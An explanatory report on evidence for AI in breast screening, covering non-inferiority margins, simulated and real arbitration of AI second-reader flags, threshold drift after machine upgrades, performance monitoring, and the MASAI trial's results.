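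A margin is easier to judge as a number of people. At 3.0 interval cancers per 1,000, a 20% rise is 0.6 per 1,000, or about 1,300 more interval cancers across the 2.15 million women screened in England in a year. Results just short of this harm would still have passed the trial's test, but passing doesn't mean that the harm is likely.

It also helps to compare the margin with the benefit of whatever the AI replaces. In Coolen and colleagues' study of 99,013 Dutch mammograms, second readers raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000. If a trial of AI as second reader allowed a loss of more than 0.8 per 1,000, an AI that found no additional cancers could pass.

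Absolute margins on sensitivity need particular care because the number of extra missed cancers they allow depends on the length of follow-up. Kelly and colleagues used a margin of five percentage points. If only cancers found at the screen count, that is about 0.4 cancers per 1,000 women. Over the study's full 39 months it is 0.9, which is more than the Dutch second readers added in total. On specificity, five points would allow 50 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, roughly doubling the first reader's 48. The AI did far better than these limits, so the margin hardly affects that study's conclusions, but a weaker system could have passed the same test. The researchers call the margin stringent by the standards of earlier breast screening studies, which suggests that those studies' margins were too loose.

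EDITH, a British randomised trial, sets a much tighter limit of two extra recalls per 1,000 women, counted after arbitration. It also tests whether screening with AI detects at least one extra cancer per 1,000. According to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial plans to include 660,000 women in three arms. One arm uses AI in place of the second reader, another uses it to decide whether a case gets one reader or two, and the third keeps double reading.

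With about 220,000 women per arm and 3.0 interval cancers per 1,000, EDITH would have around 660 interval cancers in each arm. If the rates were equal, the confidence interval for their ratio would run from about 0.90 to 1.11, or slightly wider because the trial randomises whole clinic days. Women whose images the AI can't read will have double reading but still count in the AI arms. Counting them there is the right way to predict how a real service would perform, but it makes the arms more alike and non-inferiority a little easier to show.

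### Deaths, and whether to wait for them

Screening exists to prevent deaths, but no AI trial had reported mortality when *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reviewed the literature up to 2025. Measuring an effect on deaths takes very large studies. *Long-term effectiveness and overdiagnosis in the NHS breast screening programme* (Dibden, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) followed 2.5 million women for up to 33 years. AgeX, a University of Oxford trial of one additional screen, randomised 2.8 million younger women between 2009 and 2020. Changing who reads a mammogram probably affects deaths less than adding a mammogram does, so an AI trial might have to be larger still. Developers would also have replaced the software many times before the trial reported its results.

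Survival after diagnosis is quicker to measure than mortality but a poor substitute for it. If AI moves a woman's diagnosis from age 63 to 60 and she dies at 70 either way, her recorded survival grows from seven years to ten. A trial should therefore count deaths among all the women it randomised.

Screening bodies have mostly asked for outcomes that fall between early accuracy figures and deaths. Under the UK NSC's 2021 guidance, accuracy studies were enough if an AI system found the same kinds of cancer in about the same proportions as existing screening. If it found a different mix, the committee would accept only interval cancers or longer-term outcomes, ideally from a randomised trial. Finding more low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) would call for an investigation of overdiagnosis. The AI system had to be compared with double reading plus arbitration,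 and accuracy estimates had to come from UK data that the developer had not trained on and that contained no added cancers. The committee has since replaced this guidance with an evidence review and position statement.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also called for prospective studies, partly because radiologists behave differently in laboratory tests than at work. Schiaffino and colleagues found no evidence of better long-term outcomes with AI, and they consider it mandatory to monitor AI after adoption.

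American specialists have made similar demands. Hannah Milch, who wrote the editorial *Establishing the Evidence Needed for AI-driven Mammography Screening* (2025) with Christoph Lee, told UCLA Health that the field needs prospective evidence "that AI actually changes patient outcomes". In UW Medicine's *Mammography experts caution against assuming AI’s benefit*, Lee and Joann Elmore cite an earlier generation of computer-aided detection as a precedent. American clinics adopted it widely, and large studies later found that it did not make radiologists more accurate.

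By contrast, the cardiologist Eric Topol argues in *Why All Mammograms Should Incorporate A.I.* that MASAI and the studies before it justify using AI as an aid on every mammogram now. If the extra cancers AI finds are dangerous, women screened before it is adopted lose the chance of earlier treatment. MASAI has also now reported results on interval cancers, which the older software's promoters could not offer, but it is one trial of one system in one country.

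EDITH's main analysis will use detection and recall, before the interval cancers are known. A final analysis will follow after more than three years of follow-up or a second screening round. If enrolment ends in November 2028 as planned, the last women will reach three years in late 2031. A service could reasonably adopt AI on the earlier results if it keeps its readers, so that it can still reverse the decision when the later results arrive. In its 2021 guidance, the UK NSC warned that replacing staff with AI might permanently reduce the NHS's capacity, and asked services to establish that a system keeps working before moving staff to other tasks.

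## Testing AI as the second reader on past mammograms

Until trials such as EDITH report, most of the evidence screening services have on AI as the second reader comes from running it on past mammograms. The results depend heavily on how a study assumes disagreements between the AI and the first reader would have been arbitrated, because that arbitration never took place.

### Building the simulation

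A typical simulation has four steps:

1. Researchers collect stored exams along with both readers' opinions, any arbitration decision, and a record of cancers that doctors diagnosed later.
2. They set the model's threshold on separate exams, then run the model on the study exams.
3. They keep the first reader's original opinion and substitute the model's verdict for the second reader's.
4. Wherever the local rules call for arbitration, they supply a decision, and then compare the outcome with that of two human readers.

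The last step, arbitration, is hard to simulate when the AI flags a woman whom both original readers cleared. Her exam never went to arbitration, so the archive has no decision to reuse. If AI can find cancers earlier than people do, it will be in women like her, and the study's result depends on what the researchers assume about them.

Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, ran a commercial model on 275,900 exams from Britain and Hungary. When the AI disagreed with the first reader, they used the original arbitration decision if there was one, and otherwise the original second reader's opinion. Where there had been no arbitration, the second reader had always agreed with the first, so the simulation discarded the flag whenever only the AI had flagged a woman. The AI flagged 111 interval cancers,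 but only 27 of those flags remained after this step.

Sharma and colleagues therefore expect their detection figures to be a lower bound. But the same assumption makes the AI look better on recalls than it is. At the British sites, the AI wrongly flagged about 10% of healthy women, compared with 3% to 5% for first readers, but the simulated recall rate stayed at 3.8% because the assumption also removed false alarms that only the AI raised.

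In *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024) studied 249,402 Danish exams and simulated the missing arbitration decisions, setting their accuracy to match that of the original arbitrators. This is less one-sided, but it assumes arbitrators would judge exams flagged only by the AI as well as they judged those a colleague had flagged. Accuracy held up when the AI replaced the first reader, but sensitivity fell by about 1.5 percentage points when it replaced the second reader, who was usually more experienced in this programme.

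The Dutch simulation *AI as an independent second reader* (2025) appears to have had no arbitration step. One reader plus AI detected 67 cancers that had originally been found only after the screening exam, but the recall rate was 5.0%, compared with 2.9% under double reading. It concludes that a service using AI this way would need effective arbitration.

One workflow in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening* avoids most of the problem. The AI acts as second reader only when it agrees with the first reader, and a human second reader takes over when they disagree. The archive already holds that human's opinion and the result of any arbitration, so researchers don't have to make up a decision. However, this workflow can't catch a cancer that both human readers missed.

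### The AI against first readers at five NHS services

Kelly and colleagues took particular care over follow-up. They drew 25,000 women at random from each of five services, and replaced most of those without a later screen with women of similar age and screening history who had one. They counted any cancer diagnosed within 39 months. After they excluded some women, such as those with implants or extra X-ray views, 115,973 remained. They used separate exams to set a threshold for each service, aiming for the highest sensitivity the service could cope with.

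When cancers diagnosed within 39 months were included, the AI's sensitivity was higher than the first reader's (54.1% against 43.7%) and its specificity slightly lower. For every 1,000 women, the AI flagged about 10 more than the first reader did, and the number of flagged women counted as having cancer rose from 7.54 to 9.33. So roughly one in six of the additional flags was on a woman counted as having cancer.

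The AI did best on women attending for the first time. It flagged 7.1% of them, while first readers flagged 11.8%, and it found at least as many cancers. At later screens the AI flagged more women than the human readers did. Human readers can compare a mammogram with earlier ones, which this model could not do.

With the AI as second reader, simulated reading time fell by 32%, as described earlier. At services that arbitrate every suspicious exam, cancer detection rose by 17.7%, from 8.7 to 10.2 per 1,000 women. The detection figure counts cancers in exams that would have reached arbitration or an assessment clinic, even if an arbitration panel would then have dismissed them. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't determine what arbitration would have decided from old data. The full increase would occur only if arbitration never dismissed a cancer.

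### Asking real panels to arbitrate

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with the same Google model. The study began with 50,000 women from two London centres, of whom 45,602 remained after exclusions, and 22 qualified readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the disputed exams. There were 8,732 arbitrations, with 3,449 in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm, where the model replaced the second reader.

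Each pair looked at the current mammogram and any earlier one. They then saw the first reader's notes and either the second reader's notes or the boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas. The pairs also arbitrated the human arm afresh. This was a good choice, because comparing new decisions in the AI arm with old clinical decisions in the human arm would have mixed the effect of the AI with the effect of taking part in a study.

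The combined result in the AI arm was non-inferior to that in the human arm, using a margin of five percentage points. Sensitivity was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm, a difference of 1.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2). Specificity was 96.8% in the AI arm and 96.5% in the human arm. The table shows what happened to the cancers at each step before the final result, with counts calculated from the reported percentages.

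| When the cancer was found | Total | Human arm, before arbitration | Human arm, after | AI arm, before arbitration | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the screen | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Between screens | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| At the next round | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had caught 32.4% of the interval cancers. Afterwards it had 8.8%, against 5.9% in the human arm.

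Across all cancers, the AI arm detected 17% more than the human arm before arbitration, almost exactly the gain in Kelly and colleagues' simulation. After arbitration it detected less than 3% more, a difference of nine cancers. Chance could easily account for that difference, since in the human arm, new panels given the same two human opinions dismissed 26 cancers that the original services had found.

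*How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK* (2026), by Matias and Shetty, both of Google, says the system identified 25% of previously missed interval cancers. That figure is for the model alone. The article also reports that panels overruled some of the cancers the model found, but a woman benefits only if the service recalls her. Measured by recalls, the AI arm caught four more of the 136 interval cancers than the human arm did.

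### Why panels overruled correct flags

The panels dismissed 93 women whom the AI had correctly flagged for cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening round.

Not all 93 were mistakes by the panel. Experts had marked the true position of the cancer for 84 of the women, and in 36 of them the AI's boxes had missed it. A panel that saw nothing wrong in the boxed areas of those mammograms was right about those areas. In another 20 the AI had boxed the cancer but also other areas, and in 4 it had found one cancer but missed another. In the remaining 24, the AI had boxed only the cancer. These are the clearest losses, and if the panels had accepted them, the AI arm's sensitivity would have been about 52.5%.

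Earlier mammograms probably contributed. About 75% of the 93 women had one, compared with half of all the women arbitrated in the AI arm. An area that looks the same as it did three years earlier is reassuring, and the readers knew that the AI had not compared the images. But the evidence is not strong. Readers said the earlier images had changed their decision in 66% of the overruled cases that had them, only slightly above the 60% for all arbitrated cases with earlier images in the AI arm.

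The software also drew boxes without a confidence score or a description of the abnormality, so a flag that barely passed the threshold looked the same as a near-certain one. Readers were dissatisfied with its assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of arbitrations in the AI arm overall. Of the 21 readers who answered a survey at the end, 15 trusted it only "somewhat", and 12 complained that it flagged too many calcifications. Warren and colleagues suggest showing confidence scores and the type of lesion, but they didn't test whether this would change any decisions.

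Scepticism toward AI may play a part too. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports a French experiment that gave second readers a first opinion that came at random from either AI or a radiologist. Readers were about twice as likely to correct a wrong opinion if it came from the AI. They also dismissed 13 correct flags, all apparently from the AI. The experiment included only 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer, so its rates won't apply to screening, but it suggests that the same wariness can lead readers to dismiss both false alarms and real cancers.

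The panels' scepticism was mostly justified. In Warren and colleagues' study, the panels correctly overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms. Accepting every flag would have caught the 93 cancers the panels dismissed, but it would also have meant recalling those 2,307 healthy women, about 25 for each of those cancers. Among the women actually recalled in the AI arm, about 4 were healthy for each one with cancer.

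The panels could not tell future cancers from false alarms. Based on the reported percentages, the AI flagged about 105 cancers that surfaced after the screen, and the panels overruled 80 of them (76%), close to the 74% of its false alarms that they overruled. They overruled only around 4% of its flags for cancers that the original readers had found.

A simulation that assumes perfect arbitration therefore gives an upper limit on detection, possibly a very high one. Sharma and colleagues' seemingly crude rule of reusing old opinions let through 24% of the AI's flags on interval cancers, and Warren and colleagues' panels let through about 9 of 37, also 24%. The two studies used different software at different centres, so the exact match is luck. Still, the panels showed no sign of the better result that Sharma and colleagues had hoped for outside the simulation.

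### Working out the time saved

The arbitration study also counted the work more realistically. Replacing the second reader halved the ordinary reads, from 91,204 to 45,602. But the AI could not process 4,354 of the 50,000 exams, mostly because of implants or a non-standard number of images, and these would still need two human readers. Including these exams, reads fell by 46%.

Arbitrations rose by 53%, or 1,834. If each takes as long as five ordinary reads, the extra arbitrations take as long as 9,170 reads. Subtracting these from the 45,602 reads saved leaves 36,432, which is 40% of the original 91,204. Warren and colleagues report this figure, and Matias and Shetty repeat it.

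The 40% figure is somewhat generous because the 91,204 leaves out time already spent on arbitration in the human arm. The table includes arbitration on both sides of the comparison. It also adds the exams the AI could not process, but not any arbitration of those exams.

| Work | Human arm | AI arm | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reads | 91,204 | 45,602 | −50% |
| Reads, with exams the AI cannot process | 99,912 | 54,310 | −46% |
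| Arbitrations | 3,449 | 5,283 | +53% |
| Total, counting an arbitration as five reads | 117,157 | 80,725 | −31% |

A saving of 31% is close to the 32% in Kelly and colleagues' simulation, which counted arbitration on both sides from the start. The two studies' results seemed further apart mostly because they used different denominators.

The same correction nearly removes the difference between the two centres. The published savings are 36% at one and 44% at the other. Counting arbitration on both sides, before adding the exams the AI could not process, reduces them to 33% and 34%.

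The increase in arbitration would still differ between the two centres. One arbitrated only disagreements, and its arbitrations would rise from 891 to 2,158. The other already arbitrated every exam that either reader flagged, so its arbitrations would rise by only 22%. A service of the first kind would need more than twice as much panel time, even though its total reading time would fall.

All of this assumes that an arbitration takes five times as long as a read, the figure from the 2005 timing study. If two people each spent that long on an arbitration, it would take as much time as ten reads, and the total saving would drop to about 20%. The saving would disappear only if an arbitration took as much time as 25 reads.

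### What past exams cannot show

A simulation that reuses the first reader's stored opinions will miss any change in how that reader behaves when paired with AI, because the opinions were recorded when the other reader was a colleague. A first reader who knows that AI will read the exam next might read less carefully, or might flag more women, expecting a later review to correct any mistakes. Results from the two London centres suggest that readers adjust to the review that follows. At the centre where a panel reviewed every flag, at least one of the two human readers flagged 11.2% of healthy women, compared with 6.4% at the centre where the panel reviewed only disagreements. After arbitration, the rates were nearly identical, at 3.4% and 3.6%.

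Some simulations lack even radiologists' ordinary readings of the images being studied. Dahlblom, Dustler and colleagues (2025), in *Workload reduction of digital breast tomosynthesis screening using artificial intelligence*, wanted to know how well radiologists would read flat images generated from three-dimensional scans. Nobody had read such images in their dataset, so they substituted the readings of ordinary mammograms.

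Re-running the arbitration fills one gap, but only one of the 22 readers on those panels had used AI before, and their training consisted of a ten-minute video, 100 example cases and a short pilot. Panels in a live service would gradually learn which of the AI's flags had turned out to be cancer. They might then accept more flags, and so recall more healthy women too, or they might trust the software less after months of false alarms. Fiona Gilbert, who worked on both British studies, said in O'Hare's article for Imperial College London that the arbitration findings would help determine how EDITH handles exams that a person considers negative but the AI flags.

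A simulated recall also doesn't guarantee a diagnosis. Warren and colleagues counted a later cancer as caught if the panel recalled the woman, but an assessment clinic would still have had to find the tumour, perhaps years before it caused symptoms. Where the panel recalled a woman for the wrong spot, the clinic might have sent her home. Even the figure of 8.8% of interval cancers may therefore be too high.

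Finally, past mammograms were taken on older equipment. Most of the mammograms in both British studies dated from around 2016, and newer machines may be part of the reason Kelly and colleagues had to change the threshold in their silent trial.

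## Setting and keeping a threshold at a new site

Aberdeen's screening service had a similar problem with a different AI system. Researchers there ran Mia, a commercial model, on 55,916 exams from 2016 to 2019, using a threshold the vendor had set in advance. The AI would have flagged 47.7% of the women for recall, while the service had recalled 5.0%. The vendor then calibrated the system on a separate sample of local exams, choosing a new threshold so that it would flag a workable share of cases. On the exams kept back for testing, the share flagged fell from 48.3% to 13.0%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* uses this case to argue that a programme buys "a specific version, calibrated for specific hardware".

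Four of the X-ray machines then received a software upgrade at different times, and after each upgrade the AI flagged roughly three times as many women. The share it flagged each month rose from between 8% and 13% to between 24% and 39%. The AI software hadn't changed, and the human first readers recalled about as many women as before. The service needed one threshold for images from the old machine software and a higher one for images from the new.

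### Why a threshold can fail when the ranking holds

The AI still ranked the Aberdeen exams well. Its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it scores a random exam with cancer higher than a random normal exam, was 95%. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If new image-processing software raised every score by 0.2, the order and the AUC would not change, but a threshold of 0.3 would flag every exam that would previously have scored above 0.1.

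A threshold that is too low does find more cancers. At the preset threshold, the AI caught 298 of the 303 cancers in the test exams, compared with 277 after calibration. The 21 extra cancers came with about 16,000 extra flags, or more than 760 for each additional cancer found.

The silent trial in London failed in the same way. Kelly and colleagues had set the thresholds on exams from 2016 and began the trial in late 2023. The AUC for individual breasts was 0.98 in both the old and new data, yet the AI flagged more than 11% of women at both services. After the team reset the thresholds, it flagged 6.7% and 10%, while first readers flagged 4.7% at both services. The team wanted the AI's rate to be within two percentage points of the first readers' rate, so one service just met the target and the other missed it by a wide margin. Kelly and colleagues attribute the failure to newer machines,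 a different mix of women, and human readers who had become less likely to recall healthy women.

If the ranking holds, a service may be able to repair a threshold without knowing who has cancer. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) did this by matching scores by rank. An exam that scores higher than 90% of exams on the new machine gets the score that held the same position on the old one. They tried this on mammograms from three makes of machine that their model had not seen, and found that about 250 local exams were enough. On one make, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (the Youden index) rose from 0.30 to 0.65. On the other two, the index barely changed, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity returned to roughly what they had intended.

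This method assumes that scores differ between sites only because the images do. If a larger share of women at the new site have cancer, matching by rank hides a real difference. It also can't help when the AI has become worse at ranking cases. Several of the researchers worked for Kheiron, the company that developed Mia.

### One model, several machines

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran another commercial system on 22,673 Swiss exams from three models of machine. They looked for the threshold with the highest Youden index for all the machines together, which was 23, and then for each machine.

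| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Median score (out of 100) | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Flagged at the shared threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Screen-detected cancers caught at 23 | 60 of 62 | 18 of 20 | 21 of 33 |
| Best threshold for the machine | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Flagged at that threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Screen-detected cancers caught at that threshold | 58 of 62 | 18 of 20 | 25 of 33 |

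With separate thresholds, the AI flagged 12.7% of exams instead of 18.6% and caught two more cancers overall. On the Philips machine, however, it still missed 8 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found, possibly because the developer had trained it mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Blum and colleagues suggest that a service may have to stop using the AI on such a machine.

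The exact thresholds are less certain than the differences between machines. Blum and colleagues chose and tested the thresholds on the same exams, and the GE threshold is based on only 21 cancers. The Youden index is also an odd way to choose a screening threshold because it gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a point of specificity. With 130 cancers in 22,673 exams, this treats detecting one more cancer as worth about 170 more false flags, and a screening service might prefer a different ratio.

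Different thresholds also create a risk if radiologists see the scores. A score of 20 is suspicious on the Philips machine, but about a quarter of Siemens exams score higher. A radiologist who reads images from both could easily dismiss a cancer on a Philips exam because its score looks low.

*Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) tested three AI systems on Swedish exams, and all three ranked Philips images more accurately than GE images. Applying a threshold set on GE images to Philips images raised false positives by 63% to 442%, depending on the system. Applying a threshold set on Philips images to GE images reduced the number of cancers detected by 13% to 33%. The GE threshold produced too many flags on Philips images, whereas the shared threshold in Switzerland had produced too few, so a correction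 that works for one AI product could make another one worse.

A large simulation by Sharma and colleagues seems to contradict this. It also used Mia, with preset thresholds, on exams from four makes of machine. At the three British centres, each with a different make, specificity was 89.2% to 89.9% and sensitivity was 76.9% to 79.9%. Yet almost the same version of Mia had a specificity of only 53% in Aberdeen, on machines from Hologic, one of the four makes in the simulation.

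The machine model is the likely explanation. Aberdeen used the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, on which nobody had previously evaluated Mia. Kelly and colleagues had trouble with the same machine, on which their AI flagged 10.9% of women, compared with 6.3% on an older Hologic model. A service should therefore ask a vendor for results on the exact machine model and software version the service uses. Sharma and colleagues' study can't fully separate the effect of the machine from that of the centre, because each centre contributed data from only one make. Kheiron also paid for much of the study and employed several of its authors.

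Even the settings on a mammography machine can affect how accurately AI reads the images. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) compared AI and radiologists on 28,278 exams. Each standard deviation increase in X-ray exposure was associated with a 4.5-percentage-point drop in specificity for a combination of AI models, but had no clear effect on radiologists. Stronger compression of the breast lowered the radiologists' specificity but not the AI's. Radiologists may therefore notice nothing wrong with images that the AI reads less accurately, as in Aberdeen.

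### Age, breast density and ethnicity

The women in the calibration data also have to resemble the women who attend screening. When Schurz and colleagues left women with the densest breasts, about 3% of those screened, out of the calibration data, the resulting thresholds raised false positives by 27% to 35%. Thresholds set only on women in their forties at least doubled false positives. AI ranks younger women's exams less accurately, so it needs a lower threshold to reach the same detection rate, and that threshold flags too many older women.

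*Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (Oberije, Currie and colleagues, 2025) reports ARIES, the largest British test of subgroups. ARIES tested Mia on 306,839 past exams from three English centres, using the workflow described earlier, in which a human second reader takes over if the AI and the first reader disagree. Cancer detection was slightly lower than with double reading in every group, by 0.08 to 0.24 per 1,000 women. It fell from 9.9 to 9.6 per 1,000 among white women and from 8.0 to 7.9 among all other women. Detection was non-inferior in every group, with a relative margin of 5%.

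These results are reassuring about this way of using the AI but weaker evidence about the AI itself, because human readers settled every disagreement. Only one centre supplied data on ethnicity, and the comparison grouped Asian, Black and mixed-ethnicity women together. All three centres used Hologic machines, and the team had checked the thresholds on separate local exams beforehand. Staff of the companies that make the software wrote much of the paper.

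Sensitivity is hard to measure in smaller groups because they have few cancers. Kelly and colleagues had only 21 among women of mixed ethnicity, too few to show whether the AI was worse for them. They estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per group, which they equate to 10,000 to 15,000 exams. At their own detection rate of 8 per 1,000, that many cancers would take about 19,000 to 25,000 exams.

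### Choosing a threshold locally

A service first needs its own past exams, with their outcomes and the machine model and software version used for each image. Full outcomes take three years to collect in England, and by then the machines may have changed. The service can use older exams to estimate sensitivity and recent ones, which have no outcomes yet, to check how many women the AI would flag.

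The set doesn't have to be huge. Schurz and colleagues weighted 867 exams from women with cancer and 4,334 from healthy women to match the real proportions, and got nearly the same accuracy estimates as from a full year's 41,000 exams. The exams from healthy women have to come from the same years as those from women with cancer. When the researchers combined recent cancers with older healthy exams, the resulting thresholds roughly doubled the false positives.

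The service can then decide how many flags its readers and arbitration panels can handle, and choose the threshold that finds the most cancers within that limit. It should test that threshold separately for each machine, on exams that weren't used to choose it.

The next step is a silent trial on current exams. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system that logs the input, output, time and model version for every case. These records make it easier to find the cause of a problem. In Aberdeen, researchers traced the jump in flags to the upgrade by checking the software version stored with each image.

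### What shows up in weeks, and what takes years

Take a service that screens 25,000 women a year, or about 500 a week, with an AI that normally flags 6% of them. The expected number of flags is 30 a week, with a standard deviation of

√(500 × 0.06 × 0.94) ≈ 5.3

If an upgrade doubles the rate, the service can see the problem within a week, because the AI flags about 60 women, more than five standard deviations above normal. A rise from 6% to 8% takes about a month to detect. Over 2,000 exams, the AI would flag 160 women instead of the expected 120, a difference of nearly four standard deviations. Actual weekly counts vary more than this because the mix of women changes, as Kelly and colleagues found in London. Counting first-time attenders separately helps.

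Sensitivity is much harder to track. At 8 cancers per 1,000 women, the service needs all 25,000 screens to find 200 cancers. If the AI flags 196 of them, its sensitivity is 98%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 95% to 99.5%, or 1 to 10 missed cancers in every 200.

Now suppose that sensitivity falls from 98% to 95%, so that the AI misses six more cancers a year. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number of cancers the service needs both before and after it is

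(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.05) / 0.03² ≈ 585

That takes about 73,000 screens, or nearly three years, on each side of the change. Even then, the count includes only cancers found at screening, and it is incomplete if no clinician reads the exams the AI clears.

Very large falls in sensitivity show up sooner. At the shared threshold in Switzerland, the AI missed 12 of 33 cancers on the Philips machine, where a service expecting it to miss one in ten would have predicted about three. Those 33 cancers came from 5,764 exams, less than three months' work for a service of this size. The service would have found the problem only by keeping a separate count for each machine.

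### Alarm limits

Kelly and colleagues set two limits in advance. The share of women the AI flagged could exceed the first reader's by at most two percentage points, and predicted arbitration had to stay below 2.5 times its usual level. The second limit is fairly strict, and Sharma and colleagues' simulation would have exceeded it, because arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3% of exams.

Both limits are designed to detect when the AI flags too many exams, but flagging too few can be more dangerous, so a service also needs a lower limit. On the Swiss Philips machine, the AI flagged 5.0% of exams at the shared threshold, while radiologists had sent 8.2% to a consensus conference. A manager might welcome such a low rate, even though the AI was missing over a third of the cancers.

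A limit on each week's count can also miss slow drift. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a method from quality control called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + this week's flags − expected flags − allowance)

Suppose the service expects 30 flags a week, allows 3 extra, and raises an alarm when the sum passes 25. If the AI starts flagging 36 women a week, the sum grows by about 3 a week and sets off the alarm after about nine weeks. At that rate, the weekly count would rarely pass a limit set three standard deviations above the expected number, or 46 flags.

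Sites need separate monitoring too. If the rate at one of ten equal-sized sites rises from 6% to 12% and the others stay at 6%, the combined rate rises only to 6.6%. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025), a simulation whose authors include company researchers, found that monitoring each site detected drift better than pooling them, by 1.4% to 10.3% on a score that penalises both missed drift and false alarms. The model predicted response to cancer treatment, so the size of the gain may differ in screening. Smaller sites take longer to collect enough exams to detect a change.

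*Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) describes the monitoring of one AI product across 112 medical facilities in Moscow. Before live use, the product had to reach an AUC of 0.81 on 100 exams. After that, the testers told the developer to investigate if the AI left more than 10% of exams unprocessed in a month, or analysed more than 10% incompletely. The average share of such defects fell from 9.0% to 1.0%.

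An expert also reviewed 20 random exams a month, and later 80. That is enough to notice crude faults, but 80 exams from a screening population would contain less than one cancer on average. The AUC test can't show whether a threshold still works. Employees of the developer were among the authors.

### Upgrades and the return to human reading

*A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* recommends full revalidation for a new model of slide scanner and a more limited check for an upgrade to the same model. Aberdeen's experience suggests that the limited check has to include the AI's scores, because the upgrade that tripled the AI's flags there didn't involve a new machine. The guide also recommends running some slides through both the old and the new system. Mammography services can't X-ray women twice, but they could X-ray an artificial breast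 before and after an upgrade. De Vries and colleagues suggest using such objects for monitoring. They paused all changes to the machines during their live study, which is practical for a few months but not for years.

Updates to the AI need the same care, even when they improve it. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of Transpara, a commercial system, on 117,709 Norwegian exams, all from one model of machine. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%. Of the 200 interval cancers, 89 got the top score, compared with 90 under the old version, because the new version raised 23 to that score and lowered 24 from it.

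Suppose a service had cleared every exam that scored 1 to 7, about 68% of the total with either version. The old version would have cleared 32 screen-detected cancers and 61 interval cancers, and the new one would have cleared 10 and 67. The new version is clearly better overall, but a service that had checked only the old one would not have known that the new one would clear more interval cancers.

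When an alarm goes off, the safest response is to return to double reading until someone has found the cause. Services need some human second readers anyway, because the AI can't process every exam, but covering for a complete withdrawal of the AI is much harder. If the AI had replaced the second reader in the service with 25,000 screens a year, withdrawing it would add about 480 reads a week. Over a year, that is the minimum caseload of five English readers. Upgrading one machine at a time limits the extra reading to that machine's exams and leaves the others running for comparison.

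## Running AI in live breast screening while radiologists still read every exam

A service with a working threshold can use the AI in live screening while at least one person still reads every exam. Screening programmes in Sweden, Germany and Scotland have tried this, whereas the AITIC study let the AI clear exams by itself. The Swedish trial, MASAI, measured the workload savings live, while researchers calculated them afterwards in the German and Scottish studies.

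### How MASAI worked

MASAI was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. It ran at four sites in south-west Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022, in a programme that screens women aged 40 to 74 every 18 to 24 months. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. After a radiographer took the mammogram, the image archive randomly assigned the exam to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading. The 105,934 women randomised didn't know which arm they were in, but the radiologists did, and they rolled a dice before each session to decide which arm to read.

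In the AI arm, a commercial system called Transpara gave each exam a score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of exams at each score. Only exams scoring 10 had a second reader. Readers could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but readers were told to turn the marks on only at the end of their own reading. They were also told to recall women whose exams were in the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In both arms, a reader could send a difficult exam to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

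### What MASAI found

The table combines the screening results with the interval cancers that Gommers and colleagues reported in 2026. The number of recalled women without cancer is the number of recalls minus the number of cancers.

| | AI arm | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Human reads | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
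| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Reads fell by 44%. The control arm averaged 2.07 reads per exam, so the count probably includes some consensus meetings. The trial measured reads rather than hours, and the time saved was probably less than 44%, because the AI mostly removed second reads of unsuspicious exams, which tend to be quick.

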